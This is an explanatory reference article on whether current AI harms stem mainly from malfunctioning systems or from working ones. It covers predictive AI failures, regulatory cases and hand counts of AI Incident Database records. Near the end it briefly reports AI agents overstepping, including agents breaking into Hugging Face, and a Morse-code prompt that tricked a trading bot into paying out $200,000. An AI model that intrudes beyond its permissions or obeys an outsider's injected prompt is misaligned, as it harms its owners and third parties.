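# Do present AI harms come mainly from systems that fail or from systems that work?

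## What the claim says and how to sort a harm

AI systems can harm people when they fail and when they work as intended. In Michigan, an algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts that one of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and that the state took two years to clear him. Other harms come from systems that work, as when governments use accurate face recognition to identify people in pictures of peaceful protests and then retaliate against them. Researchers disagree about which kind of harm is more common today. The answer matters for policy because product testing and truth-in-advertising law can take a broken fraud detector off the market but would not stop an accurate surveillance system.

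### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

People who think present AI harms come mainly from systems that fail often cite *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there. The book opens with an imaginary world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion, and they propose discussing each kind of AI separately.

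Two kinds of AI matter most for the argument. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, and includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and the agents that companies build on them. Predictive AI predicts a person's future behaviour or outcome to inform a decision about them. A court may use it to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, or an employer may use it to choose among applicants. Some AI is neither generative nor predictive. Face recognition, for example, compares pictures that already contain the information it needs, whereas predicting what a defendant will do over the next two years depends on events that have not happened yet.

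The authors use "AI snake oil", after the fake remedies of the nineteenth century, to mean AI that does not, and perhaps cannot, work as advertised. They write that "most AI snake oil is concentrated" in predictive AI, which they expect will probably never work because human behaviour is so hard to predict. One of their cases concerns Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over sixty-five. An algorithm estimated that an eighty-five-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after seventeen days. After those seventeen days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway.

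They also think predictive AI matters more in people's lives than the chatbots that fill the news. In an interview for Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil* feature, Narayanan said the AI with the most impact on people's lives is "by far, predictive AI." Governments and companies use it, often out of sight, for decisions about jobs, bail and medical care. If many employers buy from one vendor, the same software can reject an applicant again and again.

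These two statements do not fully support the strong claim that most present AI harm comes from predictive systems that do not work, though it is easy to infer from them. "Impact" covers good decisions as well as bad ones, and a predictive system can do harm by predicting correctly. Defending the strong claim would require showing that predictive systems hurt people mainly through their errors, and that this harm outweighs all the harm from deepfakes, chatbots and face recognition. Narayanan and Kapoor make neither comparison in their first chapter, which summarises the book's main arguments, and they do not write there that failure causes most harm, so the strong claim is an interpretation of the book.

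Narayanan and Kapoor allow for several causes of harm. They argue that finding a remedy requires knowing whether the AI failed, whether its sellers overhyped it, or whether it worked "exactly as intended". Their examples from generative AI include both failing and working systems. Software meant to detect AI-written essays does not work, and teachers who trust it accuse innocent students. Image generators do work, which is why they take business from stock photographers. In a chapter guide in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, they list face recognition for mass surveillance as AI that is harmful even if it works well. Princeton University Press's summary of the 2025 paperback also suggests that the book is about more than malfunction, since the publisher promises an explanation of why people's uses of AI should worry readers far more than anything AI will do on its own.

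The newsletter then called AI Snake Oil also put much of the blame outside the software. In a list of answers to readers' questions, it said that the harms its authors describe are "usually not solely due to tech", and that AI more often amplifies problems that society already has. It described the pattern as "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". A personnel department with a thousand applications for one post wants a way to shrink the pile, and an overworked teacher who cannot redesign every exam wants a way to catch cheats. Both will buy a product that does not work, because their problem is real and the product seems to solve it.

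### The functionality assumption

Raji and her co-authors make a more direct case for looking at failure first. They criticise the functionality assumption, the unstated premise that a deployed AI system works. Salespeople naturally encourage it, but Raji and her co-authors were surprised by how often critics of AI share it. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found that few of them mention that AI might not work as advertised. In another of their examples, auditors of hiring software typically check the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate, but rarely check whether the software can tell a good employee from a bad one. A random number generator would do well on a bias test like this. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how this focus on bias suits vendors. Two leading hiring-software companies,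 Pymetrics and HireVue, let outside researchers test their products for bias but not for whether they worked.

Raji and colleagues group the failures they found into four families:

- Impossible tasks, which no amount of engineering can rescue. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from a person's face. A face carries no such information.
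- Engineering failures, where someone designed or built the system badly. Idaho used a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. After sudden cuts led to a class action, a court forced the state to disclose the formula, and it emerged that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense.
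- Post-deployment failures, which appear only once people use the system in the world. Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's face recognition searches on images unsuitable for the purpose, which made false identifications much more likely.
- Communication failures, where a seller misstates what a product can do. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition software on members of Congress at its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting. Its own marketing had used the looser one.

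This taxonomy is based on 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals. The 283 are those in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm was due to a failure of the technology. They can show the many ways in which AI fails, but not what share of AI harm failure causes. The ratio of 283 to 800, about a third, doesn't measure that share because the excluded cases include both technology that nobody called AI and AI that did damage while working, and the repository contains only cases that came to journalists' attention.

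Their best-known argument addresses the fear that AI will work too well. For AI to be dangerous in this way, they write, it is "a necessary precondition that it works at all". They apply this to the fear that humans will lose control of a very intelligent machine with a badly chosen goal, which presumes that the industry can make AI carry out any goal it states clearly. They also apply it to the fear that propagandists will misuse language models. They call that threat credible, but think that people who dwell on it neglect the more mundane hazard of releasing a product that does not work. The argument appeared in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT.

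The logic is sound, but it applies to one system at a time. MIDAS's failure in Michigan is not evidence about face recognition, and where a system does work, fears that depend on its working are reasonable. Criminals can also do harm with a tool that doesn't work as well as advertised. A tool that fools one person in a thousand is poor by most standards, but a fraudster with a million addresses could fool about a thousand people with it.

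Earlier critics had blamed both error and purpose, often in the same book. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge fund analyst, attacked models that are opaque, operate at scale and do damage. She criticized a teacher-scoring system in Washington, D.C., for errors that led to the firing of a well-regarded teacher. She also criticized for-profit colleges' advertising, which was aimed at people in financial trouble and reached them.

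Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, studied automated welfare systems in *Automating Inequality* (2018), and readers have drawn different lessons from the book. Karpf's *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* takes her cases as proof that bad data and bad inferences do the harm, and that "the products did not work nearly as well as advertised". Raji and colleagues also classify her Indiana case as a failure. The state's governor persisted with a welfare automation project, under a $1.4 billion contract, that increased denials of applications by 54 per cent. Eubanks gave more weight to the systems' purpose. Her subtitle is *How High-Tech Tools Profile, Police, and Punish the Poor*, and she called the systems a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions in which American counties once confined people who needed relief. An official who wants fewer people on the rolls may consider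 Indiana's rise in denials a success.

### A test for sorting harms

In *How to spot real value in AI*, Murray reports two questions from Narayanan for anyone thinking of buying an AI product: does it do what its seller claims, and might it hurt people even if it does? For harms that have already happened, this reference uses a similar question of its own: would the harm have happened if the system had performed as claimed?

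A harm is failure-driven if it would not have happened had the system worked correctly. It is success-driven if it would have happened even with a correctly working system, and resulted from the system doing what its user or operator asked or its stated objective required. Some harms will be neither, because they would have happened with or without the software.

Police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a face recognition system falsely matched him to the thief. Without the false match they would presumably have had no reason to look at him, so the harm looks failure-driven, and Raji and colleagues count it among the failures. But Narayanan and Kapoor found a chain of police failures, most of them human, in all six false arrests they knew of in the United States that followed from face recognition. All six people arrested were Black. In Williams's case the police relied in part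 on a security contractor who had not been present at the theft. Narayanan and Kapoor add that police have made hundreds of thousands of face recognition searches, and that the error rate had dropped to 0.08 per cent by 2020 in studies by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

Those numbers make the technology look somewhat better than it is. The six cases are only the known false arrests, so they exclude false matches that led to a wasted interview or a search of someone's home. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a grainy still from a shop camera is harder to match than a clear photograph. They describe how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a flawed system that produced thousands of false matches and led staff to accuse innocent customers of theft. Still, they are right that the wrong match alone did not cause Williams's arrest, because officers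 also failed to check it. The test picks out the wrong match without excusing the officers. Whether the system failed also depends on what the seller promised. If the seller promised the police an identification, the system failed, but if it promised only leads for officers to check, an occasional wrong match is consistent with that promise and the police are at fault.

Mass surveillance is a clearer case. When a government uses face recognition to find and punish protesters, the harm happens because the system works as claimed. The same is true on a smaller scale at Madison Square Garden, the New York concert and sports venue, whose owner banned every lawyer from firms that had sued it. In 2022 its cameras picked out one of them, Nicolette Landi, when she came to see Mariah Carey. A more accurate system would make such harms more frequent, whereas it would have spared Williams. AI Snake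 Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, an early outline of the argument, says that face recognition keeps getting more accurate and "that's exactly why we should worry". Face recognition can therefore do harm whether it fails or works.

Allstate's pricing model matters most for the strong claim, because it is predictive AI. In 2013 the insurer wanted to set rates in Maryland that would make more money without losing too many customers. Narayanan and Kapoor say this produced a "suckers list" of customers whose rates rose steeply, with people over sixty-two heavily overrepresented. They suggest that older customers may be less likely to shop around and that the model picked up the pattern. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory, though at the time of writing Allstate used the tool in at least ten other states. They call the pricing "morally reprehensible" but also think it would probably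 have raised revenue. The model therefore worked for Allstate, and the harm to the people on the list is success-driven. Counting all harms from predictive AI as failures would misclassify it.

A customer might object that the model did fail. People expect a car insurance premium to reflect their chance of crashing, and by that standard a model that charges a careful seventy-year-old more because she will not switch insurers is a bad model. Measuring the model's accuracy will not settle the dispute, because it is about whose goal defines success. Raji and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to define functionality. They found fitness for the intended use an incomplete definition, since some intended uses are impossible. The vendor's performance claims were also incomplete, since a vendor can choose specifications that its product meets without solving the problem. Meeting the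 expectations of everyone with a stake seemed to them too broad, because it brings in wider questions of AI ethics.

Hiring software shows how far the standards can diverge. Narayanan told Hendrix, in *AI Snake Oil: Separating Hype from Reality* (2024), that many such tools are "just elaborate random number generators". For a personnel department with too many applications, though, such a tool has "done the job", because it gives the department an excuse for cutting the field to ten. When it rejects a good candidate, the harm is failure-driven if judged by the vendor's claim and success-driven if judged by the employer's real aim. The Medicare case may be similar, since the estimate of seventeen days was wrong and the insurer saved money by acting on it.

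The practical approach is to judge a system by what its maker or operator publicly claimed about it, and to record the operator's own goal wherever it would change the verdict. The public claim comes first because regulators, courts and customers rely on it when they let the system into use. By this rule, the hiring tool counts as a failure, whatever the personnel department thinks of it. Allstate's model counts as a success if the company presented it as a way to raise revenue. If Allstate had told Maryland that the new rates simply followed risk, the same model producing the same prices would count as a failure.

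## Checking whether a predictive system fails

Testing a predictive system against its public claims can reveal several kinds of failure. The outcome may be too hard for anyone to predict. The accuracy the developer reports may disappear when the tool is used on new people. Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision.

### Can anyone predict the outcome?

The largest public test of whether life outcomes are predictable is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It drew on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, eviction and whether the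 main carer had lost a job. Entrants could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been held back. Because 160 teams worked on the same data with whatever methods they chose, one team's mistakes could not explain poor results overall.

The organisers scored each entry with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the training average for everyone)

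A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means they were perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, so their squared error was only about a fifth lower than if they had guessed the average. The best scores for the other four outcomes were about 0.05. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, when the child was nine.

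Salganik, Lundberg and others later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) split prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because the algorithm has not found the best available pattern, and better methods can reduce it. Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data turn out differently. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. No algorithm could have predicted these events from data collected when he was nine.

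These results come from one study of six outcomes, mostly several years ahead, and a bail tool that looks only a few months ahead may do better. The R² scores are also hard to compare across outcomes, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out, because the outcomes' rates differ so much. In the training data, only 6 per cent of families had faced eviction, while 23 per cent had a carer in job training. Other kinds of data may also be more informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports predictions from essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958 that came close to expert assessment or beat it. The Challenge is good reason to doubt a vendor who promises accurate forecasts of people's lives, but it doesn't show that every such forecast must fail.

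### Does the accuracy hold up in outside tests?

Vendors often report accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a tool that predicts a disease, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will develop it gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and that hundreds of hospitals used the tool. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At a setting within Epic's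 recommended range, the tool raised alerts on 18 per cent of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of stays, so about one in eight patients with an alert had it.

One of the researchers explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. A hospital reading the advertised figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the definition.

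Epic released a new version in 2022, and it has done much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the original scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results largely supported the company's claim. False alarms remained common. At a setting that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. The early failure was real but fixable, perhaps because the model predicts a bodily process only hours ahead, whereas a child's grades six years from now depend on much that hasn't happened yet.

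Developers can also inflate a score by accident through data leakage, which occurs when a model's test includes information the model would not have in real use. For instance, one published model for predicting high blood pressure used whether a patient was taking drugs for it. In *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare leakage to giving away the answers before an exam.

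In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) looked for leakage in research on predicting civil wars. They examined 12 papers with shared code and data. Four claimed that complex machine learning beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and they found errors only in those four. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from an AUC difference of 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth.

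Their survey of other fields found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on their project page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These totals are minimums, since they include only errors that somebody looked for. They also cover scientific papers rather than commercial products, whose code outsiders can rarely inspect.

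### Does a good prediction lead to a good decision?

Wang and colleagues, who include both Kapoor and Narayanan, use "predictive optimization" for predictive AI that relies on machine learning. They found 47 examples and studied eight that were especially widespread or consequential. They argue that all eight share seven flaws:

- Accurate predictions can prompt useless or harmful decisions. Tutoring won't keep a student who is leaving because she is moving to another city, and setting a higher bail for someone with a high risk score can itself make reoffending more likely.
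- Developers predict a stand-in for what they care about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record whom the police arrested.
- The training data come from different people or places. In some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts there detain too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
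- Errors fall unevenly. If two groups have different rates of rearrest, a score that means the same thing for both groups cannot also produce equal rates of false alarms.
- People struggle to contest the result. Explanations and appeals need staff, and vendors sell these tools as a way to save on staff.
- People adapt to the score. Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords, which makes the score a worse guide to their ability. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

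ImpactPro, a product of the health company Optum, shows how a model can predict its target well and still fail. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used predicted cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and the American system spends less on Black patients because they have worse access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Optum promised in its sales material that clients could determine "which individuals are in need of specialized intervention programs". Judged by that promise, the harm came from a system that failed, even though a test of how well the model predicted costs would not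 have detected the failure.

The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. Wang and colleagues have only partial or circumstantial evidence of each flaw in Velogica, a life insurance tool. They also chose the eight tools for their importance, so the flaws could be less common elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their newsletter piece *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, where they write that these applications "overwhelmingly fail to work as promised". This is about as close as they come to claiming that present harms come mainly from systems that fail, but it concerns how often the tools fall short, not how much harm they do.

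Rare outcomes create another problem, because a tool can catch most of the real cases and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a benefits agency's 100,000 claimants commit fraud. A tool catches 80 per cent of them, or 800 people, but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 9,900 people. More than nine in ten of the 10,700 people it flags are therefore innocent. Even if the false alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, the tool would flag 990 innocent people, still more than the 800 guilty.

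If the seller had disclosed these rates, the tool would be working as advertised. The harm to the 9,900 depends on what the agency does next. If an official calls to ask about a discrepancy, an honest claimant loses a few minutes, but if the agency stops payments automatically, the same person may be unable to pay the rent.

### Four public scandals

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MIDAS system made findings of fraud with no human review. The state later re-examined 22,427 findings and determined that about 93 per cent were false. MIDAS followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. It looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly over weeks in which that person had earned nothing. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt.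 The software's bad inferences started the harm, and state policy made it much worse through penalties of up to four times the disputed sum and seizures of wages and tax refunds before many people knew they could appeal.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, by Wang and colleagues' count, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The tax authority used a self-learning model to choose applications for officials to check, but many families came under suspicion through investigations of their childcare agencies. Under the rules, officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake, and for years the courts let them. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) gives the scandal as an example of harm whose root cause is a lack of procedural protections such as appeals. That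 seems right, because a better model would have spared some families, but the rules would still have ruined parents who made small mistakes.

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people and used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in welfare debts from some 433,000 people. It calculated the debts by taking a person's annual income from tax records and dividing it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had properly claimed benefits. The government then told people to prove that they did not owe the money. The computers did what officials had designed them to do, so almost all the harm came from an unlawful rule and the reversed burden of proof. The scheme still counts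 as a failure by the public-claim test, because the government presented the debts as real.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people harmed by Medicare length-of-stay predictions like the seventeen-day estimate in Narayanan and Kapoor's book. The best-known tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with records of past patients. This makes it the closest of the four to predictive AI, though its owner has not published enough to show what kind of model it is. Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals against its denials but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. The 90 per cent figure isn't the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage, but the health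 news outlet STAT reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If so, the harm came largely from treating an average as a limit, and from an appeals process that few sick, elderly people used.

None of these cases allows an exact division of blame. Only the Dutch and Medicare systems made predictions from past cases, so MIDAS and Robodebt are weak evidence about predictive AI and would fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition of predictive optimization. They are still good evidence that governments deploy broken software, as Raji and colleagues argue.

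### The comparison with human decisions

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thinks critics hold predictive AI to the wrong standard. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's book, he argues that someone has to decide who gets parole or an intensive-care bed, and that people decide inconsistently and with bias. He also sees ImpactPro differently, because researchers found its bias and reformulated the algorithm to remove it, which is very hard to do with a biased official.

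The best-known figures supporting this argument come from a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors (2018), which simulated replacing judges' release decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in jailing, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Racial disparities also narrowed. If courts achieved even half of these gains, abandoning the algorithm would leave many people in jail needlessly.

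Real courts may not achieve an algorithm's potential improvement on judges' decisions, because judges decide what to do with a score. Narayanan notes that after Kentucky introduced risk scores, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities, so white defendants benefited more. He also cites Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and they concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. On that view, an algorithm that improves on judges may still jail too many people.

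Evaluations of tools in use give mixed results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects several. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no benefit. In an experiment with job services, caseworkers mostly ignored the software's recommendations. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues found that Epic's new model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, even when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the site. That is an advantage over unaided staff, although the study did not test whether the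 alerts saved lives.

Inzlicht is right that predictive models should be compared with human judgment. The Fragile Families teams did not compete against social workers or teachers, and a model with an R² of 0.2 could still beat a human guess. But his own example of a good algorithm is a points formula for graduate admissions that anyone could calculate by hand. If simple formulas do nearly as well as machine learning, as the four-variable model did, then the argument against human intuition mostly supports clear rules, which an agency could adopt without buying AI. Where nobody can predict well, Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard. Inzlicht finds this absurd for parole, and Wang and colleagues also think lotteries may be unsuitable for decisions such as bail.

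### What regulators have done about false claims

American regulators have begun to punish companies for false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 for falsely saying that it used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed. Global Predictions paid $175,000 for calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

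The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and agreed to pay $193,000. Three other businesses had promised customers large incomes from AI-powered online shops. The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews.

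Enforcement continued after the administration changed in January 2025. That April the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, though it scored 53 per cent in tests on general writing. The same month the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that human contractors made the purchases he had told investors were automated. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, citing the administration's AI policy. Rytr's was the only one of the five original cases based on what a working product let its users do.

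The SEC and FTC cases mostly concern investors and consumers who bought something on a false promise. People scored by an algorithm for bail, benefits or a job usually buy nothing and see no advertisement. Wang and colleagues would protect them by requiring developers to justify a predictive tool before anyone uses it, whereas the SEC and FTC acted after companies had made their claims to the public.

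## Counting failures and misuse in incident records

Tests of sepsis scores and bail tools can show how often predictive AI fails, but not whether it does more harm than deepfakes, chatbots or face recognition. That comparison needs a list that covers every kind of AI harm. The best-known is the AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020 and had reached record number 1697 by September 2026.

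### How the database collects cases

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public source to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. If a second newspaper covers the event, or a victim later sues, editors add the new source to the existing record. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Editors do not decide whether an allegation is true, which is why so many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

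A near harm counts as an incident only when something outside the system prevented the damage. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, that is an incident. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the definition "eventy" because a risk must turn into an event before it qualifies. A hiring tool that rejects good applicants for years without anyone noticing may never produce such an event.

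The editors' question is also broader than the test for failure-driven harm, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the AI had worked as claimed. The editors ask what would have happened without any AI, so a deepfake scam and a false face match both belong in the archive. Someone still has to classify the first as misuse and the second as failure.

### What MIT's tracker finds

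Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, and his colleagues built a tool to do some of that sorting. A language model reads the reports attached to each incident and assigns it to one of seven risk domains and one of 24 narrower subdomains. It also labels the cause as human or AI and as intentional or not, and rates ten types of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

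In an undated snapshot, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35 per cent of incidents to malicious actors and 22 per cent to "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents. For 2025 alone, the malicious share is 57 per cent. The snapshot probably dates from autumn 2025, because its figures imply a total of about 1,220 incidents and the database had reached record 1254 by the start of that November.

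The 22 per cent leaves out some failures. Another 43 per cent of incidents fall into the other five domains, which include discrimination and misinformation, and a false arrest after a bad face match could easily be classified there. The 35 per cent also undercounts harm from working systems. The model labelled 51 per cent of incidents intentional, so at least 16 per cent were deliberate but not classed as the work of malicious actors. Some of these may resemble Madison Square Garden's ban on lawyers, where a lawful operator got the result it wanted.

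According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of such failures may still have grown, because total incidents rose sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. Given that growth, the number of failures would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than 70 per cent between 2021 and 2025.

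Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that part of the growth comes from journalists paying more attention. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded for the whole of 2025. By October it held about 18,100 incidents and hazards, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

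### A count by hand

The database's editors also publish lists of new records, so readers can check the tracker's results against individual cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 109 records added from February to April 2026 into eleven groups. Four groups, totaling 54 records, consist mostly of people using working tools to do harm: scams (22), political fakes and influence operations (16), sexual abuse imagery (11) and cyber misuse (5). Three others, totaling 24, consist mostly of failures: false or unreliable documents (10); vehicles, robots and other physical systems (7); and software agents (7).

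The remaining 31 cases concern privacy and identity, chatbots, public authorities and gambling, and these groupings don't show whether the system worked. Reading the cases one by one adds 13 working systems and nine failures to the count and leaves nine cases unclear. Department of Homeland Security agents reportedly used AI-enabled surveillance against people observing immigration raids, and if so, the surveillance worked. West Midlands Police in England relied on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot when they helped decide to ban visiting football fans, which is a failure.

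The same method works for the 148 records in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, except that one group of 11 mixes agents with cyber misuse. Three of the 11 involve criminals using working tools, and five involve AI systems making mistakes or overstepping, including the agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. In the last three, an outsider tricked or tried to trick somebody else's AI. In one, a person used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok hand over $200,000 in tokens. These three count here as failures, although they resemble misuse, because a bot that worked as its owner intended would not have paid a stranger. Atherton lists the 108 records for November 2025 to January 2026 without numbered groups, so the count for that batch relies on the title of every record.

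| Records added | Total | Working systems | Failures | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 69 (64%) | 29 (27%) | 10 (9%) |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 67 (61%) | 33 (30%) | 9 (8%) |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 90 (61%) | 50 (34%) | 8 (5%) |
| All three | 365 | 226 (62%) | 112 (31%) | 27 (7%) |

Another reader would classify some of these incidents differently. The scam group includes tourists who travelled to Tasmania to see hot springs that do not exist, which looks more like an AI fabrication than a fraud. The documents group includes a Florida man who allegedly faked a video of a break-in. But a few such changes wouldn't alter the result, because even if every unclear case were counted as a failure, failures would make up only 38 per cent of the total.

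### Frauds, false citations and deleted databases

Most of the working systems in the count make fake pictures, voices or video. In one case from October 2025, advertisements with apparent deepfakes persuaded 5,000 Swedish investors to hand over 500 million kronor. In the usual pattern, as Atherton describes it, a politician or celebrity seems to endorse an investment, a social network spreads the video, and people who respond go through a series of steps ending in a money transfer. The fake only has to be plausible for long enough to make someone act. In another case, an Ontario pensioner lost nearly $1 million after a video that appeared to show Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, promoting a cryptocurrency scheme.

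Better image and voice generators would make these frauds easier, so the frauds are clear examples of harm from systems that work. How much of the harm the AI caused is less certain, because fake endorsements existed before deepfakes and editors often cannot confirm which tool a scammer used. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer.

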